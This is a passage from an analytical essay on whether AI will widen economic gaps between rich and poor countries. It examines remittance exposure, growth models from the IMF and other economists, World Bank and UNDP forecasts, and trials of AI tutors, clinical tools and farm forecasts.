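Murugan and colleagues identify another way AI could affect a country that hardly uses it. Migrants send part of their wages home, so if AI reduces their earnings abroad, their families lose income. Among the 19 countries in their data where remittances exceed 10% of GDP, 18 appear more exposed when the researchers account for this effect. In Honduras, Guatemala and El Salvador, remittances are about a quarter of GDP, and over 80% of them come from the United States.

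Tajikistan is the main example. Its own exposure score is 0.222, lower than those of almost four-fifths of countries, but it received $6.8 billion in remittances in 2024, equal to 47.9% of GDP. In the latest breakdown by country, for 2021, Russia accounted for $2.31 billion of $2.92 billion, or 79%. Multiplying the two percentages gives the finding that remittances from Russia equal 37% of Tajikistan's GDP (nearer 38% before rounding). That estimate combines figures from different years, and the breakdown is itself an estimate based on where migrants live. Russia's share may have changed considerably since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

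After adjusting for remittances, Murugan and colleagues put Tajikistan's exposure at 0.300, which would place it in the top quarter of countries. But this is slightly higher than Russia's own score of 0.298. It can't be an average of Tajikistan's home economy and Russia's, and appears to be the average for the countries that the money comes from. Remittances equal to 47.9% of GDP make up about 32% of GDP and remittances combined. Weighting the two sources of income accordingly gives:

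0.68 × 0.222 + 0.32 × 0.300 = 0.247

Tajikistan would then be near the middle of the ranking. Remittances do make it more exposed, but not unusually so.

Even this is probably too high, because Russia's score reflects all its workers, including accountants and managers, whereas many Tajik migrants there work in construction and other manual jobs that generative AI can't do. The same is true of many Central Americans in the United States. AI could still reduce migrants' earnings if displaced office workers competed for manual jobs or if the host economy shrank. It could also raise them if Russia grew richer and built more. For now, Russian immigration policy and the value of the rouble are much greater risks to Tajik families than AI.

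### People missing from the records

UNDP's premise is stronger for public services. An automated welfare system can help only the people it has records of, and records are less complete in poorer countries. Schellekens warns that people without a digital identity could lose access to benefits automatically. Some governments and charities have tried to use mobile phone data to find poor households. They survey a sample of households, train a model to link patterns of phone use to poverty, and use it to score all subscribers. People without a phone get no score, and families that share one may be scored wrongly. The World Bank concludes from a case in Bangladesh that such algorithms are not yet a solution for identifying poor people.

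Officials who draw up lists by hand can also exclude people, by overlooking remote villages or favouring their relatives. A flawed algorithm may still reach more of the poor than they do. AI makes matters worse when a government uses it to replace a system that worked better, or when it leaves people without an official to complain to.

Complete records don't prevent mistakes either. Australia has excellent tax and benefit data, but its automated "Robodebt" scheme wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. Lawyers and journalists exposed the errors, and the government repaid the money. The case illustrates UNDP's vulnerability gap, because the same errors could have continued for much longer in a country with weaker courts and a less free press.

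### Foreign systems, surveillance and data breaches

Schellekens also expects poorly regulated countries to become dependent on foreign systems that they can't audit. But a government may be able to check a system without seeing inside it, by comparing its decisions for women and men, or for different regions, and reviewing a sample by hand. This requires staff who can analyse the decisions and a contract that gives the government access to them. Many poor governments lack both, and would have the same difficulty with software from a domestic company. The added problem with renting AI from abroad is the loss of control.

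AI also makes surveillance cheaper, because software can search more camera footage and messages than any police force could review. UNDP worries that governments will use safety technology to profile people and discourage dissent. The World Bank thinks people are more vulnerable to monitoring and misinformation where institutions are weak, as they more often are in poor countries. But surveillance depends on a government's politics as well as its budget, and some rich states watch their citizens closely. Such monitoring seriously harms human development, but it may do little to widen income gaps.

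UNDP's landing page adds that by 2027 over 40% of AI-related data breaches may come from misuse of generative AI. This matches a prediction that the consultancy Gartner published in February 2025, but UNDP omits that Gartner's prediction was about improper use across borders, such as an employee pasting confidential data into a chatbot hosted abroad. The figure is a share of breaches, so the prediction could come true even if the number of breaches fell, and it does not show which countries would suffer them.

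### Electricity and water

UNDP expects data centres to use nearly three times as much electricity and twice as much water by 2030. The World Bank projects that their electricity use will only double by then. The projections may differ because they start from different years. The World Bank cites an International Energy Agency estimate of 17% growth in demand from AI-related data centres in 2025. At that rate, electricity use would double in about four and a half years and triple in seven.

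Schellekens fears that countries with fragile, fossil-fuelled power systems will host "data farms" for the rest of the world, bearing the environmental harm and getting little of the value. Most of the poorest countries are in no immediate danger of this because they have hardly any data centres. The United States has most of the world's AI compute and so bears most of the local burden. Middle-income countries fit UNDP's description better. Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia are among the ten largest recipients of foreign investment in data centres.

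The investment brings these countries foreign currency and construction work, but data centres need few staff once they are running. If the electricity supply doesn't keep up with demand, households and factories pay more for power. A centre cooled with water from a dry river basin also competes with farmers for that water. Governments could charge the owners for these costs, but many offer them financial incentives instead because they are competing with other countries for the investment. The World Bank warns that the returns are uncertain.

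## What economic models predict for rich and poor countries

Unequal preparation leads to unequal income only if it changes how much workers produce, where people invest, or what countries can charge for their exports. Economists have modelled all three effects, and most find that AI favours rich countries. The size of the advantage, and sometimes which countries gain it, depends on which workers the economists assume AI will replace.

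### Why high wages attract machines

Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2022), in *Will the AI revolution cause a great divergence?*, built the model closest to UNDP's thesis. The equations below come from the working-paper version, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020). A rich region and a poor one both produce output, Y, in the same way:

Y = A × K^0.35 × X^0.65

X = [e^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−e)^(1/σ) × (b × Z)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

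K is ordinary capital, such as buildings and tools. X is the combined work of people and "robots", which here include AI software. L is the number of workers, Z is the stock of robots, b is how productive each robot is, and e sets the relative importance of people. σ measures how easily robots replace people. At σ = 3, firms switch readily to robots when wages rise.

A stands for everything else that makes an economy productive, and it is the only thing that differs between the regions. Alonso and colleagues set it so that the rich region has 15 times the income of the poor one, about the gap between the United States and low-income countries. Robots work equally well in both regions, but firms buy more of them where workers are expensive:

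robots per worker in the rich region ÷ robots per worker in the poor region = (rich wage ÷ poor wage)^σ

Wages are about 14 times as high in the rich region, so at σ = 3 it has about 2,800 times as many robots per worker. Alonso and colleagues then double b. Robots already earn 4% of income in the rich region, while the poor region has hardly any to improve. Solving the equations with their settings gives these long-run results:

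| σ | Robots' initial share of income in the poor region | GDP gain, rich region | GDP gain, poor region | Income ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 15.0 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 14.5% | 0.9% | 17.0 |
| 3 | 0.02% | 39% | 0.1% | 20.8 |

The gain in the rich region is so large at σ = 3 because firms buy many more robots once the robots improve, and more ordinary capital to use with them. Wages there rise by only about 12%, and workers' share of income falls from 61% to 49%.

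In this model, the poor region falls behind because its labour is cheap, even though both regions can buy the same robots at the same price. This supports UNDP's conclusion but also implies that better access to AI would not be enough to prevent divergence.

The result depends on σ, which nobody has measured well for AI. Alonso and colleagues compared 43 countries using 2010 data and found that those with 1% higher manufacturing wages had about 1.65% more industrial robots per worker. Based on this and similar evidence, they suggest a value between 1.5 and 3, but they say that a proper estimate is beyond their paper. In their data, robots also spread quickly to places with lower wages. Middle-income countries' share of the world's industrial robots rose from about 5% in 2010 to almost 24% in 2016, mostly because of China.

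The wage effect is probably weaker for chatbots than for robots. If AI can do an hour of clerical work for 10 cents, an employer saves 95% of the cost in a poor country where clerks earn $2 an hour, and nearly 100% in a rich country where they earn $40. Employers in both countries have good reason to use it. The dollar saving is still about 20 times as large in the rich country, so AI companies will try harder to win customers there.

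### Investment and export prices

Better robots also raise the return on investment in the rich region, so people in the poor region lend their savings abroad. At σ = 3, the poor region's stock of ordinary capital shrinks for a long time, and its GDP falls before it recovers. Wages fall at first in both regions, but further and for longer in the poor one.

Lenders in the poor region earn interest, so in the long run the region consumes more than it produces. If its government stops people from lending abroad, the region avoids most of the disruption but loses nearly all of that benefit. The model treats each region as a single household, so it does not show that the people who earn the interest are unlikely to be those whose wages fell.

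To study export prices, Alonso and colleagues add a second good to the model and divide workers into skilled and unskilled. Skilled workers make up 30% of the workforce in the rich region and 2% in the poor region. The poor region makes only the good that needs more unskilled labour. Robots replace unskilled workers, which makes this good cheaper, and the rich region starts producing more of it. If robots replace these workers easily enough, the poor region's GDP falls permanently, whereas in the other versions of the model it always rises in the end.

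### If AI replaces office workers instead

Alonso and colleagues assume that machines replace unskilled workers, but language models mostly affect office and knowledge work. They note in a footnote that if machines replaced skilled workers instead, the price effect would reverse, and the poor region's exports would become more valuable relative to its imports.

Bangladesh, for example, sells clothing and buys software and engineering services from abroad. If AI makes those services cheaper, Bangladesh can buy more of them for each shirt it sells. The Philippines and India export office services, so the same fall in prices would hurt an important part of their exports. The price effect of today's AI probably helps many of the poorest countries and harms some that have been catching up by exporting services.

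Poor countries could still fall behind in relative terms because they have less office work for AI to improve. The OECD paper *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) gives this as a reason low- and lower-middle-income countries may benefit less. If robots become able to do factory and farm work cheaply, the price effect would again hurt poor countries, as in the original model.

### The IMF's regional forecasts

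Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, put numbers on the gains for eight groups of countries. They start from earlier simulations for the United Kingdom, in which AI raises total factor productivity, meaning the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by 1.3–3.4% over ten years. They then scale this gain for each region:

region's productivity gain = UK gain × (region's preparedness × exposure) ÷ (UK preparedness × exposure) × access

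Preparedness is the IMF index described earlier. Exposure is the share of jobs in occupations that AI affects more than the median occupation. Access is 1 if a region can get the chips, data and software it needs. Cerutti and colleagues enter the results into the IMF's model of the world economy, which adds the effects of investment, trade, interest rates and government policy.

For the United States, the formula gives a ten-year productivity gain of 1.5% in a low scenario and 4.3% in a high one. With full access everywhere, GDP after ten years is higher by these amounts:

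| Region | Preparedness | Jobs exposed in non-traded sectors | GDP gain, low scenario | GDP gain, high scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 67% | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 56% | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| EU and Switzerland | 0.68 | 60% | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 0.64 | 43% | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 0.50 | 46% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
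| Other emerging Asia, with Russia | 0.50 | 41% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 47% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Rest of the world | 0.35 | 47% | 0.7% | 2.2% |

Non-traded sectors, such as shops, schools, hospitals and construction, make up more than half of every region's economy.

According to the abstract, the gains in advanced economies "could be more than double" those in low-income countries. In the detailed results, the US gain is exactly double that of the low-income group, and the European gain is about 1.6 times as large. The ratios exceed two only in comparison with the "rest of the world" group, which consists mainly of low-income countries. The group labelled low-income has eight members, including Bangladesh, Nigeria and Cambodia, which the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income. Most of the poorest countries are in the "rest of the world" group, to which Cerutti and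 colleagues assigned the low-income group's preparedness and exposure scores.

These results imply less divergence than the headline suggests. In the high scenario, AI raises annual growth by about 0.26 percentage points more in the US than in the low-income group. Before the pandemic, a country with a tenth of another's income was growing roughly 0.9 to 1.6 points a year faster. If that pace returned, AI would slow convergence without reversing it. For countries that have stopped catching up, AI would widen the gap.

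Cerutti and colleagues tried two other scenarios. In the first, low-income countries and emerging economies other than China have only half the access, perhaps because of export restrictions. The US gain is then more than three times that of low-income countries, though the difference in growth is still only around 0.35 to 0.4 percentage points a year. In the second, governments in these countries raise preparedness to the level of the best country in their group, and the gap narrows but doesn't close.

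The result depends heavily on preparedness. Low-income countries have more exposed jobs in their non-traded sectors than China does, yet they gain less, partly because their preparedness score is about half of China's. The formula makes gains proportional to this score, so a country with half the score gets half the productivity boost from the same exposure. Cerutti and colleagues cite research on earlier technologies to justify including preparedness, but they assume that gains are proportional to it. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a 2025 BIS working paper, uses the same index to study 56 economies, so its forecasts aren't an independent check on the IMF's.

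The model leaves out unemployment and the difficulty of reorganising firms around AI. It also has no foreign ownership, so American shareholders receive no profits from AI businesses abroad. Counting those profits would probably make the income gap wider than the GDP gap.

Cerutti and colleagues get nearly the opposite result on investment from Alonso and colleagues. In their model, advanced economies invest more but also export more, because AI makes services such as health care cheaper there and their currencies lose value in real terms. Exports rise by more than investment, so these economies' net borrowing from abroad is lower than it would be without AI. It is therefore far from certain that AI will draw capital out of poor countries.

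### Losing the low-wage advantage

Poor countries have often grown by making things more cheaply than rich ones. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) warn that AI could end this advantage and reverse the gains of the past half-century.

Suppose the labour in a shirt costs $8 in a rich country and $1 in a poor one, and shipping costs $2. The poor country can deliver the shirt for $5 less. If a machine does 90% of the work at the same cost in both places, labour costs fall to 80 cents and 10 cents. The poor country now saves only 70 cents on labour, less than the cost of shipping, so the factory moves closer to its customers.

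Not every machine has this effect. Korinek and Stiglitz propose asking whether a machine makes employers want more or fewer workers at the old wage. As with call centres and programmers, the answer depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. They think AI is likely to reduce demand for workers more often than earlier technologies did.

AI could also hurt countries that export raw materials. In a simple economic model, skilled labour and natural resources each earn a fixed share of world output. If AI helped manufacturers use materials more efficiently, and the share of resources fell from 10% to 7%, world output would have to grow by 43% to keep the exporters' income the same. Using fewer resources is good for the environment, but it could seriously hurt a country that exports little besides copper or oil.

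A government can tax the winners from a new technology to compensate the losers, but not if the winners live abroad. Korinek and Stiglitz see little prospect of rich countries paying compensation voluntarily. They expect some countries to escape the problem. China, for instance, may be among the winners because it has already moved far enough beyond cheap labour.

Korinek and Stiglitz wrote before ChatGPT and stressed how uncertain the effects of AI were. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* extends the argument to services. People in developing countries who work remotely for foreign companies earn two to four times as much as they would in manufacturing, and many governments hope to move workers straight from farming into such jobs. If AI can do everything a remote worker does at a lower price, that move will no longer be possible. Relatively few people have these jobs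 today, so the larger loss would be the jobs that are never created.

### Knowledge work across borders

Outsourced office work often has two levels. For example, a support agent in Manila handles ordinary requests and passes the difficult ones to a specialist in New York. *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (Ide and Talamas, 2026) models this arrangement. In the model, before AI, the advanced economy specialises in hard problems and the emerging economy in routine knowledge work. AI then turns computing power into agents that can replace people.

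The effect on workers depends on whether AI can work alone, according to IESE Insight, the magazine of the business school where Ide and Talamas teach. If it can, the most knowledgeable people specialise in solving problems and use AI agents for other work. AI may replace the least knowledgeable workers, or leave them with the least successful managers because the best managers use AI instead.

The same logic suggests that poorer countries would gain from AI that only answers questions, because the agent in Manila could solve more problems without the specialist in New York and keep more of what the customer pays. If AI handles the ordinary requests itself, the specialist no longer needs the agent. Firms in the Philippines could still gain from autonomous AI if computing power were cheap enough for them to run it themselves and they had enough experts to handle the hard cases.

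A country's ability to do this may depend on education. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) distinguish countries above and below a threshold of human capital, meaning people's ability to learn and apply new methods. They advise governments to check whether AI mainly helps skilled workers and capable firms or makes technology cheaper to adopt throughout the economy. Poorer countries would have a much better chance of catching up in the second case.

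Autonomous AI could also help countries with few knowledge workers for it to displace. danbjork's *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* points out that a less educated person could ask such a system for a whole marketing strategy, whereas an assistant that reformats spreadsheets helps only people who already use spreadsheets. Malawi, which has few knowledge workers, might therefore want a different kind of AI from the Philippines, which has more.

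So far, AI use in developing economies seems mostly limited to a small group of professionals. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, find that use spreads more slowly beyond this group in countries where English isn't an official language. They estimate from usage data that AI is worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP.

### UNDP's growth forecasts

UNDP gives three forecasts in its press release. AI could add around two percentage points to annual GDP growth in Asia and the Pacific, raise productivity by up to 5% in sectors such as health and finance, and bring the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) nearly $1 trillion in extra GDP over the next decade. UNDP gives no source or method for any of them in the release. The ASEAN figure resembles a 2020 estimate by the consultancy Kearney of nearly $1 trillion by 2030, and may therefore predate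 ChatGPT.

The growth forecast is very high. An economy growing 6% a year instead of 4% would be about 21% larger after ten years. In the IMF's high scenario, AI adds only 3.5% to China's GDP over that time and 3.0% to the rest of emerging Asia's.

The three forecasts are also hard to reconcile. If every sector became 5% more productive, GDP would rise by about 5%, so the productivity gain can't add two points to growth every year unless it is also annual. ASEAN's economies produce about $4 trillion a year. Two extra points of growth would add about $1.3 trillion to their output in the tenth year and around $6 trillion over the decade. UNDP's $1 trillion is therefore roughly consistent with its growth forecast if it refers to extra output per year by the end of the decade, but far too low if it refers to the total.

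None of the three figures implies divergence. They cover only Asia and the Pacific, and UNDP doesn't compare them with gains elsewhere. If AI did add 21% to developing Asia's GDP and about 5% to that of the United States, it would speed up convergence. The forecasts could support UNDP's thesis only if most of the growth went to the region's richer countries, and UNDP gives no breakdown by country. The contrast between finance and agriculture suggests that richer countries would gain more, but not how much more.

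### The range of estimates and the AI they assume

Other forecasts differ widely. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the US president's Council of Economic Advisers lists estimates by academics, banks and consultancies, including the economists Daron Acemoglu and Iñaki Aldasoro, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Oxford Economics, McKinsey, Goldman Sachs and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

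| Estimate | Effect on the level of GDP | Period | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.9–1.6% | 10 years | United States |
| Penn Wharton | 1.5% | 10 years | United States |
| Cerutti and colleagues | 1.3% to nearly 4% | 10 years | World |
| Oxford Economics | 1.8–4% | 8 years | United States |
| McKinsey | 2.4–4.1% | Long run | World |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% | 10 years | World |
| PwC | 1–15% | 10 years | World |
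| Alonso and colleagues | 4.7–19.5% | Long run | United States |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | 20–45% | 10 years | United States |

Except for the models of Cerutti and Alonso and their colleagues, these figures are for the United States or the whole world, so they don't show how poor countries would fare. Even with a large global gain, the gap between rich and poor countries could narrow or widen.

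The Council of Economic Advisers thinks recent investment seems to rule out the lowest estimates, because spending on AI raised US GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. But building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody uses it productively. The low estimates concern AI's later effect on productivity, so the building boom is weak evidence against them.

Much of the disagreement comes from a few inputs. Cerutti and colleagues compare Acemoglu's calculation with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who use the same framework:

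productivity gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of all costs

| | Tasks exposed | Worth automating | Saving in labour costs | Productivity gain over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% |

The inputs give these totals when labour is about 57% of costs. The assumptions about tasks and savings come from research published between 2022 and 2024, when AI mostly answered questions or did short tasks. By late 2026, AI agents could often independently complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. All three inputs are probably higher now, at least for work on computers, and Acemoglu's look much too low.

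Stronger AI would not necessarily widen the gap between countries in proportion to its capabilities. The IMF classes about 60% of jobs in advanced economies as highly exposed to AI, against 26% in low-income countries. If AI and robots could eventually do nearly every task, exposure would approach 100% everywhere. This source of divergence would then disappear, and differences in wages, electricity and ownership would matter more.

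The model of Alonso and colleagues also allows a more extreme outcome. In the σ = 3 case, once robots are about four times as productive as at the start, the rich region can keep growing indefinitely by using robots to produce more robots, without more workers. The poor region, relying on its own investment, would reach that point only when robots were about 55 times as productive as at the start. Shortages of energy, land or materials could stop such growth much earlier. In a review of the field, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) notes that forecasts for AI this strong depend heavily on their assumptions. The Council of Economic Advisers leaves such AI out of its analysis, and all but one of the estimates it lists assume that AI replaces only part of human labour.

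Income would then depend much more on who owns AI and what they charge for it. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) finds that the wages of people who help to build AI rise faster than GDP, while the wages of workers it can replace fall as AI gets cheaper. The paper models a single economy, where a government can tax the first group to compensate the second. A government couldn't do this if the two groups lived in different countries. A monopoly would also charge more for AI than competing companies would. If AI saves a Philippine firm $100, the firm and its customers keep $90 when competition holds the price at $10, but $20 when a single foreign supplier can charge $80.

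## The case that AI could help poorer countries catch up

The growth models mostly measure how much AI speeds up existing work, but optimists point to work that hardly anyone in a poor country does now. Low-income countries have about one radiologist per million people, compared with 104 in high-income countries, according to the World Bank. In Nigeria, a single government farm adviser may serve 5,000 to 10,000 farmers. Training enough specialists would take generations. If software can read a scan or recognise a crop disease for a few cents, people who now get no expert help could get some within a few years. That help can reach them by text message or voice call, so their country needn't build its own data centres. This would be a form of leapfrogging, or skipping a stage of development, as many countries did when they adopted mobile phones without landlines.

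Suppose doctors correctly diagnose 90% of people with some disease in a rich country but only 20% in a poor one, where most patients never see a doctor. Software that gets 70% right is of little use in the rich country, but it could raise the poor country's rate by 50 percentage points. If the software improves to 98%, the rich country gains 8 points and the poor one 78. But a diagnosis helps only if the patient is then treated. If four in ten of the newly diagnosed patients can get treatment, the 70% software would lead to treatment for another 20% of all patients in the poor country, which is still a large gain.

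AI can narrow the gap between countries in this way only if it supplies scarce expertise well and cheaply, on devices people already have. People must then be able to act on the advice, which may require medicine, fertiliser or a loan. Poorer countries must also gain proportionally more from AI than rich countries do. UNDP accepts that expertise is scarce and that AI can supply some of it, in areas such as diagnosis, tutoring and credit. But because of the capability gap, it doubts that poorer countries will gain more than richer ones without deliberate policy.

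### The World Development Report 2026

The World Bank made the fullest case for optimism in August 2026, in *World Development Report 2026: The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. According to its press release, AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. In the foreword, the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, uses that phrase about extending medical, legal, educational and farming services to people who lack them, which is a more modest claim than achieving a century of income growth in a decade.

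The World Bank thinks AI's value to a country depends on what AI can do, how concentrated the AI industry is, and how much the country has of the electricity, schools, data and institutions that people need to use AI well. Concentration makes countries dependent on a few suppliers, but it also lets them use models that someone else spent billions of dollars developing.

Countries can then adopt existing AI tools, adapt them to local conditions, or build leading models themselves, with each option more expensive than the last. The World Bank expects adapting to bring most developing countries the largest benefits, because imported tools often fit badly. For example, a British model for identifying patients with suspected COVID-19 became much less accurate on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different. Developers can adapt an open model by training it further on local data, as a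 Chilean-led group of more than 60 institutions did when it built Latam-GPT from Meta's Llama 3.

The World Bank places much of its hope in "small AI", which its *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) defines as affordable tools that run on everyday devices and solve specific local problems. A model with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) needs 2–20 gigabytes of memory and can run on a phone or laptop without an internet connection. In 2022, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion was about as capable. Some small models have a narrower purpose than a chatbot. Nuru, for example, identifies crop diseases from a photo of a leaf. It works offline on a phone and was more accurate than farm advisers in a test.

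The World Bank also counts large models as small AI if people can reach them from a basic phone. Ask Viamo Anything, for example, answers spoken questions on an ordinary call, using a model in a distant data centre. Users of such a service don't need to buy a smartphone, but their country still depends on a foreign supplier, which it wouldn't if the model ran on the phone itself.

The bank surveyed 3,813 firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. About a fifth of those with 5 to 19 workers used AI chatbots, compared with a quarter of similar firms in the United States. The gap is surprisingly small, but none of the six countries is low-income, and the survey covered only formal firms with at least five workers. More than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed, so the survey missed most businesses.

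Several of the World Bank's warnings resemble UNDP's. The bank thinks countries can leapfrog single-purpose technologies, such as landlines, but rarely general-purpose ones, because each builds on earlier ones. That rule is too strict, since a country can electrify without having had steam-powered factories. But AI needs electricity, and fewer than half of people in low-income countries have it. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones. The bank also concedes that it is hard to find definitive evidence of AI speeding up growth or improving public services at scale.

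### Where the World Bank and UNDP disagree

Gill writes in the foreword that developing economies have "more to gain—and less to fear" from AI than richer ones. But the World Bank's own estimates of average potential growth (the rate an economy can sustain without overheating) over the 2020s suggest that developing economies don't have more to gain.

| | Without AI | With AI, most optimistic scenario | Added by AI |
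|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 1.2% | 3.6% | 2.4 points |
| Developing economies | 4.1% | 4.9% | 0.8 points |
| Developing economies' lead | 2.9 points | 1.3 points | |

In this scenario, AI adds three times as much to growth in rich countries as in developing ones. Developing economies still grow faster, but their lead in growth falls by more than half. These figures are for whole economies. Because populations are growing roughly 0.7 points a year faster in developing countries, their lead in growth of income per person would drop from about 2.2 points to 0.6. At those rates, a country with a tenth of a rich country's income would need nearly four centuries to catch up instead of about one. Fast growth in China and India also raises the developing-country average, so many other developing countries would probably fall further behind rich ones. In the least optimistic scenario,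 AI adds only 0.1 points to growth in rich countries and makes little difference to how fast developing countries catch up.

These estimates assume that countries keep using AI at their current rates. The World Bank attributes about two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains to rich countries' wider use of AI. For example, if a rich country gains 2% and a poor one 1%, equal use would raise the poor country's gain to about 1.7%. The rich country would still gain more because more of its jobs involve work that AI can do.

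The optimists' better reply is that these estimates leave out the benefit optimists care about most. The estimates start from the jobs people already have, so they count no benefit when software gives patients in a district without a radiologist their first scan readings. Better health and schooling would raise incomes later, and they matter for their own sake. Nobody has a good estimate of the size of this missing benefit.

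UNDP and the World Bank therefore disagree less than the titles of their reports suggest. Both expect AI to help poor countries in absolute terms, and the World Bank warns that AI could widen gaps between countries "without deliberate action", which is close to UNDP's thesis. But the bank thinks cheap, adapted tools can work around many of the shortages in poor countries, while UNDP expects those shortages to hold them back. The bank also thinks fewer workers in poor countries are at risk, while UNDP emphasises how little protection those workers have. Much of the remaining contrast arises because the World Bank mainly asks whether developing countries would be better off with AI than without it, while UNDP asks whether they would keep up with richer ones.

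### Trials of AI tutors

The best evidence that AI can supply scarce expertise comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets a tool. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports on a World Bank trial with 759 secondary school students in Nigeria. One group practised English for six weeks with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, while a comparison group had no chatbot.

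Students with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the researchers' test, enough to move an average student to about the 62nd percentile. However, the test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which the comparison group had less chance to learn. The gain was 0.23 standard deviations in English alone and 0.21 on the students' regular third-term exam. Students at all levels benefited, but those who started with better marks gained the most.

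Rori, an AI mathematics tutor in Ghana, works by text message on basic phones. In a trial with about 1,000 students in 11 schools, some schools added two 30-minute sessions a week for eight months. Their students gained 0.36 standard deviations, at a running cost of about $5 per student. The World Bank describes this as nearly a year of learning. Elsewhere it treats one standard deviation as at least 4.7 years of ordinary schooling in low- and middle-income countries, which would make Rori's effect about 1.7 years. Such conversions are unreliable, and they produce large figures partly because students in many of these countries learn so little in a normal year.

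Both programmes gave students extra lessons, so the trials can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of extra practice. That matters less to a ministry with no other affordable way to provide the lessons. But a fairer test of AI would compare it with an extra hour of worksheets or with older educational software.

Access to a chatbot can also harm learning. In a Turkish trial with 839 high school students, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did worse after losing access to it than students who had never had it. They had apparently let it do the work for them. A version designed to protect learning reduced the harm.

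The most useful evidence from 2026 is a World Bank synthesis of six studies in China, Ghana, Nigeria, Türkiye and the United States. On average, 30 sessions with an AI tutor raised scores by 0.12 standard deviations. The gains were much larger in the Ghana and Nigeria trials, where the estimates were higher than nine of the ten from the United States. AI tutors may therefore help most where teaching is weakest, as the catching-up argument requires. The support is weak because the studies covered different subjects and ages, and some of the American students also had human tutors.

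### Trials with businesses, clinics and farms

Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran a five-month trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, randomly giving some a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those that had been doing badly got about 8% worse. With effects of that size, a strong business that started out earning twice as much as a weak one would end up earning two and a half times as much.

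The difference probably comes from how the entrepreneurs used the advice. According to the World Bank, owners of weaker businesses were more likely to follow generic suggestions that didn't suit them, while owners of stronger ones asked for more specific advice and applied it more successfully. This suggests that AI advice may be most useful to people who already have some expertise. AI has improved greatly since GPT-4, and a newer model might prompt owners for details about their business before recommending anything. That could help owners of weaker businesses most, but someone would have to repeat the trial to find out.

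Support for clinicians has also had mixed results. In a clinical trial in Kenya, a language model alerted health workers to possible mistakes and gave them feedback. They kept better records and followed guidelines more closely, for example on drug choice and dosage, but their patients' outcomes did not improve significantly. In a study of nearly 40,000 visits, OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics, reported in 2025 that clinicians with such a tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Even with better care, patients may recover at the same rate if most have minor illnesses or if the clinic lacks what the tool recommends.

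In a Nigerian study that the World Bank describes, health workers liked the model's feedback but were poor at telling good advice from bad. The model recommended more laboratory tests than local conditions called for. It also relied on the workers' written notes, so it often could not identify what they had missed. Researchers in Rwanda tried to avoid this problem by recording consultations, but nearly a quarter of the recordings were inaudible or incomplete.

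Narrower tools that read medical images have done better. In Bangladesh, clinics with AI screening for diabetic eye disease examined 39.5% more patients a day. In Rwanda, patients were 30.1% more likely to follow up on a referral when AI graded their images than when they had to wait for a person to grade them. These are measured effects on screening and referrals, but neither figure shows how many people kept their sight.

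Costs depend heavily on what the AI replaces. An Indian government assessment found that software for detecting tuberculosis on X-rays was cheaper and more accurate than radiologists at clinics in Maharashtra. In mobile lung-health camps in Nigeria, where health workers already asked people about their symptoms, adding portable X-ray machines and the software found only eight more cases and raised costs considerably. The software can also detect tuberculosis before symptoms appear, which may justify the expense where the aim is to eliminate the disease.

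Good evidence of this kind is rare. A 2026 review of AI in frontline health care found 9,762 studies of digital health tools that use AI, but only 17 measured the effect on health, quality of care or costs in places with few resources.

Weather forecasts may be the most promising case for farmers. In a randomised trial across 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana, researchers gave some farmers a forecast of when the monsoon would begin, weeks before they had to plant. Farmers who learned that the rains would be better than they expected spent up to a third more on their crops. Those who got bad news cut back and ended up with as much as $560 more in net savings. The World Bank estimates that such forecasts bring more than half the benefits of large irrigation schemes.

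The World Bank calls the Telangana system AI, but the forecast came from a method that is arguably closer to conventional statistics. Researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research developed it to find early signs of the monsoon in temperature and humidity data. The trial is good evidence for the value of a forecast, and newer AI models may provide similar forecasts cheaply elsewhere. A single forecast also serves every farmer in a district, so unlike a tutor or a business adviser, it costs hardly any more to provide to a million people than to a thousand.

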